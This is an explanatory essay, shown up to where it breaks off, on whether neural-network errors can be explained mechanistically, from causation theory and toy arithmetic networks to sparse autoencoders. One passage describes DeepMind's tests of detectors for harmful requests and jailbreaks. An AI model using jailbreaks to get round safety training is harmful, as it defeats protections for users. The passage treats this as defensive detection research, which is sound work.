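# Can deep-learning systems be understood step by step, and can their individual errors be explained?

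## What would it take to explain why a network made a mistake?

A neural network is a computer program that multiplies and adds numbers. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets most of these numbers by running through examples. Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains networks with many layers of such arithmetic, and it has produced programs that recognise photographs, play Go and write text. These programs make mistakes, and often nobody can explain a particular one, even though a computer can print every number that went into it. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability look for explanations in the computations of the network's internal parts. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this work to recovering readable source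 code from a compiled program.

### From numbers to an answer

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing anything negative with zero. The output is called the neuron's activation. With inputs 3 and 4, weights 2 and −1, and a constant of −1, the total is 1, which this rule leaves unchanged, so the activation is 1. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The weights stay fixed after training, but the network computes new activations for each photograph or sentence.

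Training usually starts from random weights. The procedure runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After many rounds the weights fit the examples, without anyone having written down a rule such as "wolves have longer muzzles".

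A language model is a network that continues text. The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Every layer then adds the outputs of two steps to each token's list. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step, which contains the neurons, processes each position separately. Apart from rescaling steps, the final list is a sum of contributions from all the parts before it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is why one can try to divide a prediction among the parts that produced it.

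After the last layer, one more multiplication gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. If only two tokens existed, with logits 2 and 0, the first would get a probability of about 88 percent. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. So if a model gives Lyon as the capital of France, the immediate reason is that the logit for "Lyon" was higher than the logit for "Paris", or close enough that the software picked "Lyon" by chance.

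### The complete record

Anyone who has a network's weights can replay its error one multiplication at a time. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) had the code, the weights and every elementary operation of an image classifier, but they still could not say how it told a cat from a dog.

Lillicrap and Kording argued that understanding needs a compact description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody has found such a list for Go, and any short list leaves out rules that still matter a good deal. They expected networks for rich tasks to resemble Go, because most of the information in the weights comes from the world, and the world is full of odd facts that can't be derived from anything simpler (balloons are made of rubber or foil, and clowns often hold them). Engineers could not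 readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the shrunken versions were unreadable.

This argument concerns whole networks, and it leaves open the possibility that someone might find a good intermediate language for describing them. A single error could be much simpler to explain, but the explanation must still be compact. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) observe in *Why Should I Trust You?* that if thousands of inputs contribute to a prediction, no reader will understand why the prediction was made, even if they can see every weight.

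### A husky in the snow

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into wolves and huskies with this formula, an invention for illustration:

score = 3 × snow − 2 × blue eyes − 0.5

"Snow" is 1 if the photograph contains snow and 0 if not, and likewise for "blue eyes". A positive score means wolf and a negative one husky. A photograph of a blue-eyed husky in the snow scores 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the classifier labels it a wolf.

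Without the snow, the score would have been −2.5 and the label correct. Changing the constant from −0.5 to −1.5, or cutting the weight on snow from 3 to 2, would also have corrected the label, since either change makes the score −0.5. The error therefore depended on the snow, its weight and the constant together. The blue eyes lowered the score, but not enough to prevent the error.

| Photograph | Score with constant −0.5 | Score with constant −1.5 |
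|---|---|---|
| Snow, blue eyes | 0.5 (wolf) | −0.5 (husky) |
| Snow, brown eyes | 2.5 (wolf) | 1.5 (wolf) |
| No snow, blue eyes | −2.5 (husky) | −3.5 (husky) |
| No snow, brown eyes | −0.5 (husky) | −1.5 (husky) |

Which item counts as "the cause" depends on the comparison. The snow is the cause if we compare the photograph with one of the same dog on grass, and the constant is the cause if we compare the classifier with a second one that has the lower constant and gets the same photograph right. Some philosophers think causation itself is relative to a comparison. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) gives the example of Paul, whose smoking a pack a day rather than nothing caused his lung cancer, but whose smoking one pack rather than two did not.

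Most people would still name the snow, probably because the constant is there for every photograph, much as oxygen is there for every struck match. The same encyclopedia entry describes an old view on which this preference reflects only what we find noteworthy: scientists from an oxygen-free planet would happily call the oxygen a cause of the flame. An engineer who can edit the constant and cannot edit the weather has a similar reason to choose differently. (Not that this edit is a good repair. As the table shows, a brown-eyed husky in the snow still comes out as a wolf.)

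The formula is made up, but the husky example comes from a real experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier. They picked twenty training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then fitted a weighted sum to activations from an early layer of Inception, an image network from Google. On sixty further photographs, the classifier output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

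The researchers then showed ten predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Next, the students saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, a method that hides patches of a picture in many combinations, records how the prediction changes, and highlights the patches that mattered most. After that, only 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. The sample was small, and no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the gain may not be due to LIME. The experiment is decent evidence that an explanation can help people notice a simple cause. Because the researchers had planted the flaw, it is much weaker evidence that LIME would reveal a cause nobody knew about.

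### Four questions in one

People who ask why a network failed may want different kinds of information. They may want to know which details of the input mattered, which for the misjudged husky were the patches of snow. They may instead want to know how the network's internal computation turned those details into an answer. Explaining that would require identifying the activations in Inception that respond to pale ground and following them through the weighted sum, which LIME can't do because it treats the classifier as a black box. Or they may want to know what in the training led to the mistake, which was the use of twenty hand-picked photographs.

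Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that separate research communities study inputs, internal parts and training data using much the same techniques. Researchers can grey out part of an image, switch off a neuron, or delete a training example and retrain the network, then compare the outputs before and after. The first two take one more run of the finished network, but deleting an example takes a whole new training run, so researchers mostly use approximations. Removing one thing at a time also misses whatever matters only in combination. Testing every combination is infeasible for training data because n examples give 2ⁿ possible subsets to train on.

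Finally, an explanation may need to address why this case failed when similar ones did not. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, distinguishes "why this output rather than that one?" from "why this output here, but another output there?" He illustrates the first question with a classifier that correctly labels a picture as a crow. An explanation of why it is a crow rather than a magpie should mention the absence of white plumage, not the beak and feathers, which magpies also have.

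Comparing two actual cases can give a different answer from asking which details mattered. With its constant at −1.5, the invented classifier gives a brown-eyed husky in the snow a score of 1.5 and labels it a wolf, but it gives a blue-eyed husky in the snow −0.5 and labels it correctly. Snow added more to both scores than anything else did, but because it added the same three points to each, only eye color can explain why they differ. Miller's earlier survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), gives an everyday example. "She was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning.

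Miller argues that contrastive explanations are simpler because the explainer can leave out everything the two cases share. Explaining a network's error may therefore not require describing the whole network. In Miller's model, however, the explainer already knows the causal structure. With a neural network, we know the structure of the arithmetic, but we still have to find the causal structure in terms of recognizable features such as snow and eyes.

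### One error and a kind of error

"Snow makes this classifier mislabel huskies" is about a kind of error, while "the snow in this photograph caused this wrong label" is about a single event. Philosophers call the first "type causation" and the second "actual causation". *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates the difference with "smoking causes lung cancer" and the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking gave him cancer last year.

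The two can differ. If the invented formula gains another term, 3 × forest, a blue-eyed husky in a snowy forest scores 3.5. Removing either the snow or the forest lowers the score to 0.5, which still means wolf. The oldest test for a cause is whether the effect would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the idea to David Hume in 1748 and its modern form to David Lewis in 1973. By that test, neither the snow nor the forest caused this error, which can hardly be right.

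Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, offer a way out. They describe a situation by a set of variables, with an equation for each variable that the model is supposed to account for. To ask what would have happened otherwise, one overwrites a variable with a new value and solves the remaining equations again. An event is then an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

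1. The event and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the event would have removed the outcome, if necessary after setting some other variables to new values, provided that those settings would not have disturbed the outcome on their own.
3. The event contains nothing superfluous. (Otherwise "lighting a match and sneezing" would count as a cause of a fire.)

In their example, two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. Each match still counts as a cause because, without the other, the fire would have depended on it. By this definition, the snow and the forest both caused the husky error.

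Halpern later tightened the second condition so that other variables may be held fixed only at the values they actually had. The snow alone no longer counts as the cause, because with the forest held in place the label stays "wolf" whatever happens to the snow. The cause is the snow and the forest together.

The stricter rule is useful when there is a backup cause. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit anything, Suzy's throw correctly counts as the cause. A network may likewise contain a part that contributes nothing until a researcher disables another part. Following the rule, the researcher could hold this backup at its value from the original run. Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition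 is the right one, but the versions agree on the plain cases, in which removing one thing reverses the outcome.

In all versions, whether something is a cause depends on the model. Only variables with an equation in the model can be causes, so if nobody writes an equation for oxygen, oxygen cannot have caused the fire. An investigator who treats the weights as fixed background has ruled out the constant in the husky formula as a cause before starting. Halpern and Pearl see this as a strength, because it turns a dispute about causes into one about which model better represents the situation.

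The equations for forest fires are educated guesses, but a network's equations are the program itself, so anyone who has the weights can rerun the same input with one activation changed. Some claims about single errors therefore seem easy to check, such as what would have happened had a given activation been zero. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that most claims about single errors remain unverifiable, partly because one has to specify what stays fixed. That seems right for claims about what would have happened "without the snow", which a rerun can't settle until someone decides which activations stand for snow and what should replace it.

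Language models complicate this because the software often draws the next token at random, so the same prompt may produce the right answer next time. On Lewis's account of chancy events, a cause is something without which the effect would have been much less likely. If an edit lowers the probability of the wrong token from 60 percent to 5 percent, then whatever the edit changed was a cause of the error, even though the wrong token could still appear after the edit.

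### Four standards of evidence

Explanations of an error vary in how well they are supported. The minimum is a plausible account, which fits the known facts but has not been tested. The 12 students who mentioned snow before they saw any explanation had such an account, and it happened to be right. But all the students had also speculated about other patterns, and ten photographs gave them little basis for choosing among them.

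An explanation can be tested by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the output changes as expected. The change could be painting out the snow in a photograph, or overwriting an activation inside the network, for instance with its value from another run (activation patching). Joshi and colleagues stress that such an experiment shows only that the edit shifts the output on average over the inputs tried. It doesn't show whether the edited part was necessary or whether other routes lead to the same answer. The researchers labelled 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They judged a claim's strength largely by its verbs ("encodes", "mediates"), so the figure measures loose wording more than false findings.

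One can also be wrong about what an intervention changed. Painting dark grass over the snow flips the husky's label, but it would do the same if the classifier responded to any pale ground. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to use each one to predict which unseen images the classifier will get wrong and which it will get right, then test both groups. The snow and pale-ground explanations give the same predictions for winter scenes but opposite ones for a husky on a white beach. However, a feature can predict errors without causing them. If every snowy picture came from one camera with a faint blue tint, the tint would predict the errors as well as the snow did, and only an intervention would show that it didn't cause them.

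The most demanding standard is a guarantee, which is a proved statement about every input in a stated set, or about the average over a stated distribution. The original husky formula has only four possible inputs, all listed in the table, so we can be certain that it outputs "wolf" exactly when there is snow. Real images are too numerous to list. Even a picture of ten by ten black or white dots has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, about 10³⁰, so a guarantee for a working network has to come from formal proof. A guarantee also doesn't necessarily explain anything. We could prove that a classifier labels every husky in some set of studio portraits correctly and still not know why it mislabels huskies in the snow.

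## Has any neural network been understood completely?

Several research groups have reported fully reverse-engineering a neural network, but all of those networks were tiny. The best known adds two numbers modulo 113, which means it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113.

### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to do these sums. It had one layer and 512 neurons, and they trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. For thousands of rounds it did well only on the pairs it was trained on. Then its accuracy on the other pairs climbed to nearly 100 percent, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. The network could not have memorised answers it had never been shown, so it had to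 be computing them.

Nanda and colleagues concluded that it represents numbers as angles. If the numbers from 0 to 112 sit evenly around a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and going past a full turn takes care of the remainder. The angle for a number a is wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle. With k = 14, each number sits 14 places on from the one before. For each frequency, the calculation has three steps:

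1. The network looks up the cosine and sine of wa and of wb.
2. The attention step and the neurons combine them into the cosine and sine of w(a + b), using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. The last multiplication gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

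With modulus 7, frequency 1, a = 3 and b = 6, the sum is 9, so the right answer is 2, which scores cos(2π) = 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score cos(2π/7), or about 0.62. The answers 0 and 4 score about −0.22, and 5 and 6 score about −0.90.

With modulus 113, the neighbours are much closer together, and the runner-up scores cos(2π/113), or 0.9985. A disturbance of 0.002 in the scores could therefore cause an error. Choosing another frequency only changes which wrong answer comes second. With k = 14, the runner-up is the answer 8 places away, because 8 × 14 = 112, one less than the 113 that make a full turn.

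The trained network avoids this problem by adding the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The answer 8 places away scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two scores nearly cancel. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, 16 places away, scores about 2.6, which increases the margin from 0.0015 to 2.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting frequencies from the logits. Deleting any of the five greatly increased the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70 percent, so the network's other computations were not helping. Four more networks, trained from different random weights, used the same method with other frequencies. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the logits, and a formula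 with a single frequency fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well.

The network made no errors on the roughly 8,900 pairs it had never seen, so there were none to explain there. A single wrong answer among those pairs would have pushed the average loss above 0.00007, and the measured loss was 0.00000024.

### The clock and the pizza

The account soon changed. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and reported that some used a different method. They called the angle-adding method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

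A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and the line from the centre through it reveals the sum. The trouble comes when the two numbers are on opposite sides. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. In the formula for the scores, this weakness appears as an extra factor:

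score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

In the modulus-7 example, 3 and 6 are nearly opposite, so the extra factor is only 0.22. The right answer now scores 0.22 and its neighbours 0.14, which shrinks the margin from 0.38 to 0.08.

Zhong and colleagues checked this by keeping only one of a Pizza network's circles. Accuracy fell to 32.8 percent overall, and to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the formula predicts. Accuracy was 91.4 percent with three circles and 100 percent with all six, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are close together on another. This is a tested explanation of one kind of error, although the researchers had to damage the network to produce the errors.

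Two years later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disputed that there were two methods. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they downloaded the original Clock and Pizza networks and looked at the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, these inputs formed a filled disc, the shape you get by averaging pairs of points on a circle. They found the same pattern in hundreds of newly trained networks, and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". If they are right, step 2 of the account by Nanda and colleagues needs rewriting, though its scoring formula still describes the output well.

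McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already proposed a single strategy behind all these networks. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and combining several frequencies leaves only one candidate. They proved that if frequencies are chosen at random, the number needed to separate the correct answer from the others by a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in trained networks followed the same trend.

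Even a correct formula for the output does not explain how the neurons produce it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that earlier researchers had only run every input through the neurons and checked that the right waves came out. The paper explains how the neurons produce these waves in Pizza networks. Each neuron contributes a thin rectangle, and the rectangles together approximate the area under a curve. By a trigonometric identity, that area is proportional to the cosine the network needs. The pattern held in another 150 networks.

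The circular arrangement of numbers has held up best. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes it as a robust pattern across studies of modular addition. But of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy, only 34 percent passed their strict test for circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and nobody has worked out those networks in the same detail.

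### Two complete explanations of the same network

Something similar happened with a harder task, in which the network receives two rearrangements of five objects and has to name the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. There are 120 possible rearrangements, and combining any two always gives one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a collection a group, and they call combining its elements multiplication.

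Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network turns each of the two rearrangements into a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the matrices, and gives the highest score to the rearrangement that matches the product. The circle method is a special case, because a matrix can also describe a rotation. In their main network, two kinds of matrix accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in the logits, and removing the rest left the loss unchanged. They wrote that they could "completely characterize" the circuits that networks learn on this task.

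Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They also claimed a complete reverse engineering, but described a different algorithm. In their account, each neuron corresponds to a class of rearrangements, such as all those that move the first object to third place. The neuron's two inputs cancel if the result belongs to that class. Otherwise, the neuron raises the scores of answers outside the class, so the network finds the answer by elimination.

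Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained how they work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not shown how the neurons multiply matrices. The elimination account was too loose because many different weights would satisfy it, including some that give wrong answers. Wu and colleagues noticed that the matrices shuffle a small set of points among themselves. For rearrangements of four objects, for example, these points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. Each neuron handles a pair of points, and adding up all the pairs gives the right answer the highest score.

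To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues tried to use each one to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without running every input. With the elimination account, they never proved an accuracy above zero. With their own account, they proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of 100 networks, but nothing useful for about half, although those networks were also accurate. A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, since the proof may underestimate the network's accuracy. But when they inspected the failures, they found that many of the networks did not work as their account described. They claim to understand only about half of the networks.

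Stander and colleagues had supported their account with interventions inside the network. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network that could not have been using the elimination method, and the results still favored that account. The interventions could have shown that an explanation was wrong, but passing them was only weak evidence that this one was right.

### AlgZoo and the 32-parameter limit

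In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, as a challenge to the field. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers set by training. ARC's researchers have spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Given 0.3, 1.2 and −0.5, such a network should pick the first position. It reads the numbers one at a time and updates a few neurons after each.

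One can easily measure such a network's accuracy by running it on many random lists and counting the mistakes. ARC asks instead for a calculation that deduces the accuracy from the weights and comes at least as close to the true value as sampling does with the same amount of computing. The reasoning is that someone who knows why a network works should be able to calculate its accuracy.

The smallest example has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 lists. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is never wrong and whose method is easy to see. After reading both numbers, one of its neurons holds the second number minus the first, and the other holds the first minus the second, with negative values replaced by zero. For the list 3, 5 the neurons hold 2 and 0, and the output weights turn these into logits of 2 for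 the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the 3.

The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its weights are slightly off. For some lists, it in effect multiplies one number by about 1.0005 before comparing. If the numbers are 1 and 0.9997 and it multiplies the second, it compares 1 with 1.0002 and gets the order wrong. ARC calculated that two random numbers fall within this narrow band about once in 13,000 times, very close to the measured error rate, so the explanation covers the network's mistakes as well as its successes. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

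ARC also has a stricter test, called surprise accounting. An explanation that relies on many coincidences doesn't explain much, so ARC counts them in bits, with one bit for each yes-or-no check that could easily have gone the other way. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights added 14 bits, comparing coefficients in four kinds of case added 4, and finding two pairs of coefficients equal to within one part in 2,048 added 22, for a total of about 40. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, also measured in bits. It judged that 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, though it had no exact figure for the amount of selection.

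The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time. Going through every case separately is already unattractive, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list. ARC used approximate symmetries among the weights to handle many cases together. The resulting estimate was about as efficient as sampling. The researchers think they "more-or-less" understand the network, though they say this is less clear than for the smaller one. They also used their analysis to build an improved version by hand, which is 99.99 percent accurate.

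The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 percent of the time. It has far too many cases to list, so the researchers instead looked for neurons with a recognisable function. One neuron tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Others compare the latest number with the maximum of a list that has one number missing. These maxima are useful because, when the missing number is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time.

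But the trained network differs from the hand-built one. ARC could describe 5 of the 16 neurons this way. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and the small inaccuracies in each description add up. ARC had no good way to estimate the network's accuracy from these descriptions, and it would consider an estimate that matches sampling a major breakthrough.

Readers who took up the challenge have made some progress. One found that four neurons closely follow a simple formula involving the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another set every number except the top two to zero, and accuracy rose to 100 percent, which suggests that the smaller numbers contribute to the mistakes by interfering with the comparison. The same reader found that the network behaves quite differently depending on which of the top two comes first, and began to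 write its steps as simpler linear operations. These are good descriptions, but they don't yet provide an estimate of how often the network is right.

ARC argues that fully understanding such models is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large language models, which can do the same tasks easily. That seems right under ARC's own definition of full understanding. Explaining one wrong answer is a smaller job. It could start from the experiment with the top two numbers, by restoring the other eight one at a time to see which brings the error back.

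### Networks trained to be readable

Nobody trained these networks to be easy to understand, but researchers at OpenAI have tried this with others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections to follow. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they froze everything outside the circuit at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

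One task is to close quoted text with the same type of mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later attention step uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit determines whether a nested list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. From this, the researchers predicted that long lists would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The undamaged network did make this kind of error.

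Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers struggled to keep circuits understandable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also explained circuits only for selected tasks, so most of each model remains unexplained.

### What "completely" has meant

| Network | What researchers explained | Were its errors explained? |
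|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | The scoring formula; later work revised how the network computes it | It made none on unseen pairs |
| Rearranging five objects | About half of 100 networks | There were almost none to explain |
| AlgZoo, 10 parameters | The whole calculation | Yes, as near-ties |
| AlgZoo, 32 parameters | Most of the calculation | Largely: ARC could estimate their rate and build a better version |
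| AlgZoo, 432 parameters | 5 of 16 neurons | No, apart from the clue about smaller numbers |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Circuits for a few tasks | One kind, predicted in advance |

Only the 10-parameter network has an explanation that covers every step and also accounts for its mistakes. For modular addition, "fully" meant a formula that fits the outputs and passes deletion tests, and researchers were still revising the steps behind it two years later. Researchers could also learn little about errors from the arithmetic networks, which made very few. They explained some mistakes in larger networks, such as those with opposite numbers on a circle or brackets in a long list, by understanding one mechanism well and working out where it should fail.

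## Can the parts of a large language model be read?

To explain the small networks, researchers looked for neurons with a recognisable function, such as tracking the largest number so far. A large language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and until recently most researchers thought that few of them had a recognisable function. If so, researchers would learn little about the cause of a mistake from knowing which neurons were active during it.

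### Why neurons seemed unreadable

The best-known example is a neuron in Inception, the image network behind the husky experiment, that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning it appears to have several unrelated functions. If it is active when the network mislabels a photograph, that alone doesn't tell us whether the network detected something cat-like or car-like.

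Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. Nick Cammarata, who studied Inception's neurons at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls two measurements from 2023 in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Researchers at Anthropic scored neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14 for how well a person could interpret them, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

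The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the input or of the intended output) than it has neurons. It can do so because each feature corresponds to a particular mixture of neurons, which researchers call a direction, rather than to its own neuron.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that stand for five concepts, including "dog", "apple" and "heart". Suppose the two activations are coordinates on a sheet of paper, and each concept is an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a regular pentagon to one of its corners. A later layer can check for a concept with a weighted sum that measures how far the activations point along its arrow. Calling the other two concepts "eye" and "tree", the readings are:

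| Concepts present | Dog | Apple | Heart | Eye | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Dog and heart | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If the later layer ignores every reading below 0.5, it correctly detects a dog that appears alone. But when a dog and a heart appear together, it wrongly detects an apple and misses both the dog and the heart. Superposition would therefore cause some errors itself. These errors would be rare if most concepts are absent most of the time. Two independent concepts that each appear in one passage in a thousand appear together in only one in a million.

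The same post describes a toy network that Anthropic trained to store 400 features with 30 neurons, too few for each feature to have its own. If large language models work this way too, researchers have to recover the directions before they can study anything else.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The main tool for recovering directions is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. For each token it does the following:

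1. It takes a list of activations, x, from one place in the language model.
2. It passes them through a layer of neurons that replace negative totals with zero. This gives a much longer list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which should be zero.
3. Each feature has a fixed direction, d₁, d₂ and so on. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant list b, to rebuild the activations: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

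Training adjusts the weights and directions to reduce this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features. Researchers choose the number λ to set how much the penalty counts.

The penalty matters because different combinations of features can rebuild the same activations. In the pentagon example, "apple" at strength 1 produces the same activations as "dog" and "heart" at strength 1.62 each, so either version can rebuild them without error. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.10 for the first version and 0.32 for the second, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly wrong, because reducing "apple" to 0.95 lowers the total loss from 0.10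 to 0.0975. Some newer designs instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero.

After training the autoencoder, researchers name each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. They don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find, so it may find some that nobody thought to look for. But they have no list of the model's true features to check the results against.

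Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by making artificial data from features they chose themselves. Three of the four leading designs they tried recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate into features, but the result shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well from mostly the wrong features.

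### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a language model. Some requests included jailbreaks, text added to get round a model's safety training. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples, much like the husky classifier. They expected a detector built on a few clean concepts to depend less on accidental patterns, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

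They fitted the detectors to 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A detector with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe fitted to the activations rebuilt by the autoencoder also did worse than one fitted to the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

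Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected in an online exchange that the test provided little evidence about autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not yield better detectors, because the experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that the team had also weighed several other failed applications and known defects such as missing features. He would have accepted a detector slightly worse than the probe, but such a large gap suggested to him that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts.

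Detecting harmful requests is also a different job from explaining an error. The person building the detector knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it, which someone investigating an unexplained mistake usually lacks. In the same project, the autoencoders helped the researchers notice that their harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended with brackets. Such differences are accidental clues, like the snow that the wolf classifier relied on. But the advantage may be small even here. Smith and colleagues thought they could plausibly have found the differences without autoencoders, given more time, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from simpler methods when looking for accidental patterns and poor data. The DeepMind team kept using sparse autoencoders for exploration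 but stopped giving priority to improving them.

### Were neurons readable all along?

Cammarata helped to find some of the original evidence for superposition, but he now argues that he and his colleagues misread it. He says the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have. Another famous example seemed to show the network spreading a car feature across several dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata says that nothing in the later layers uses that combination, and that he knows of no second published example.

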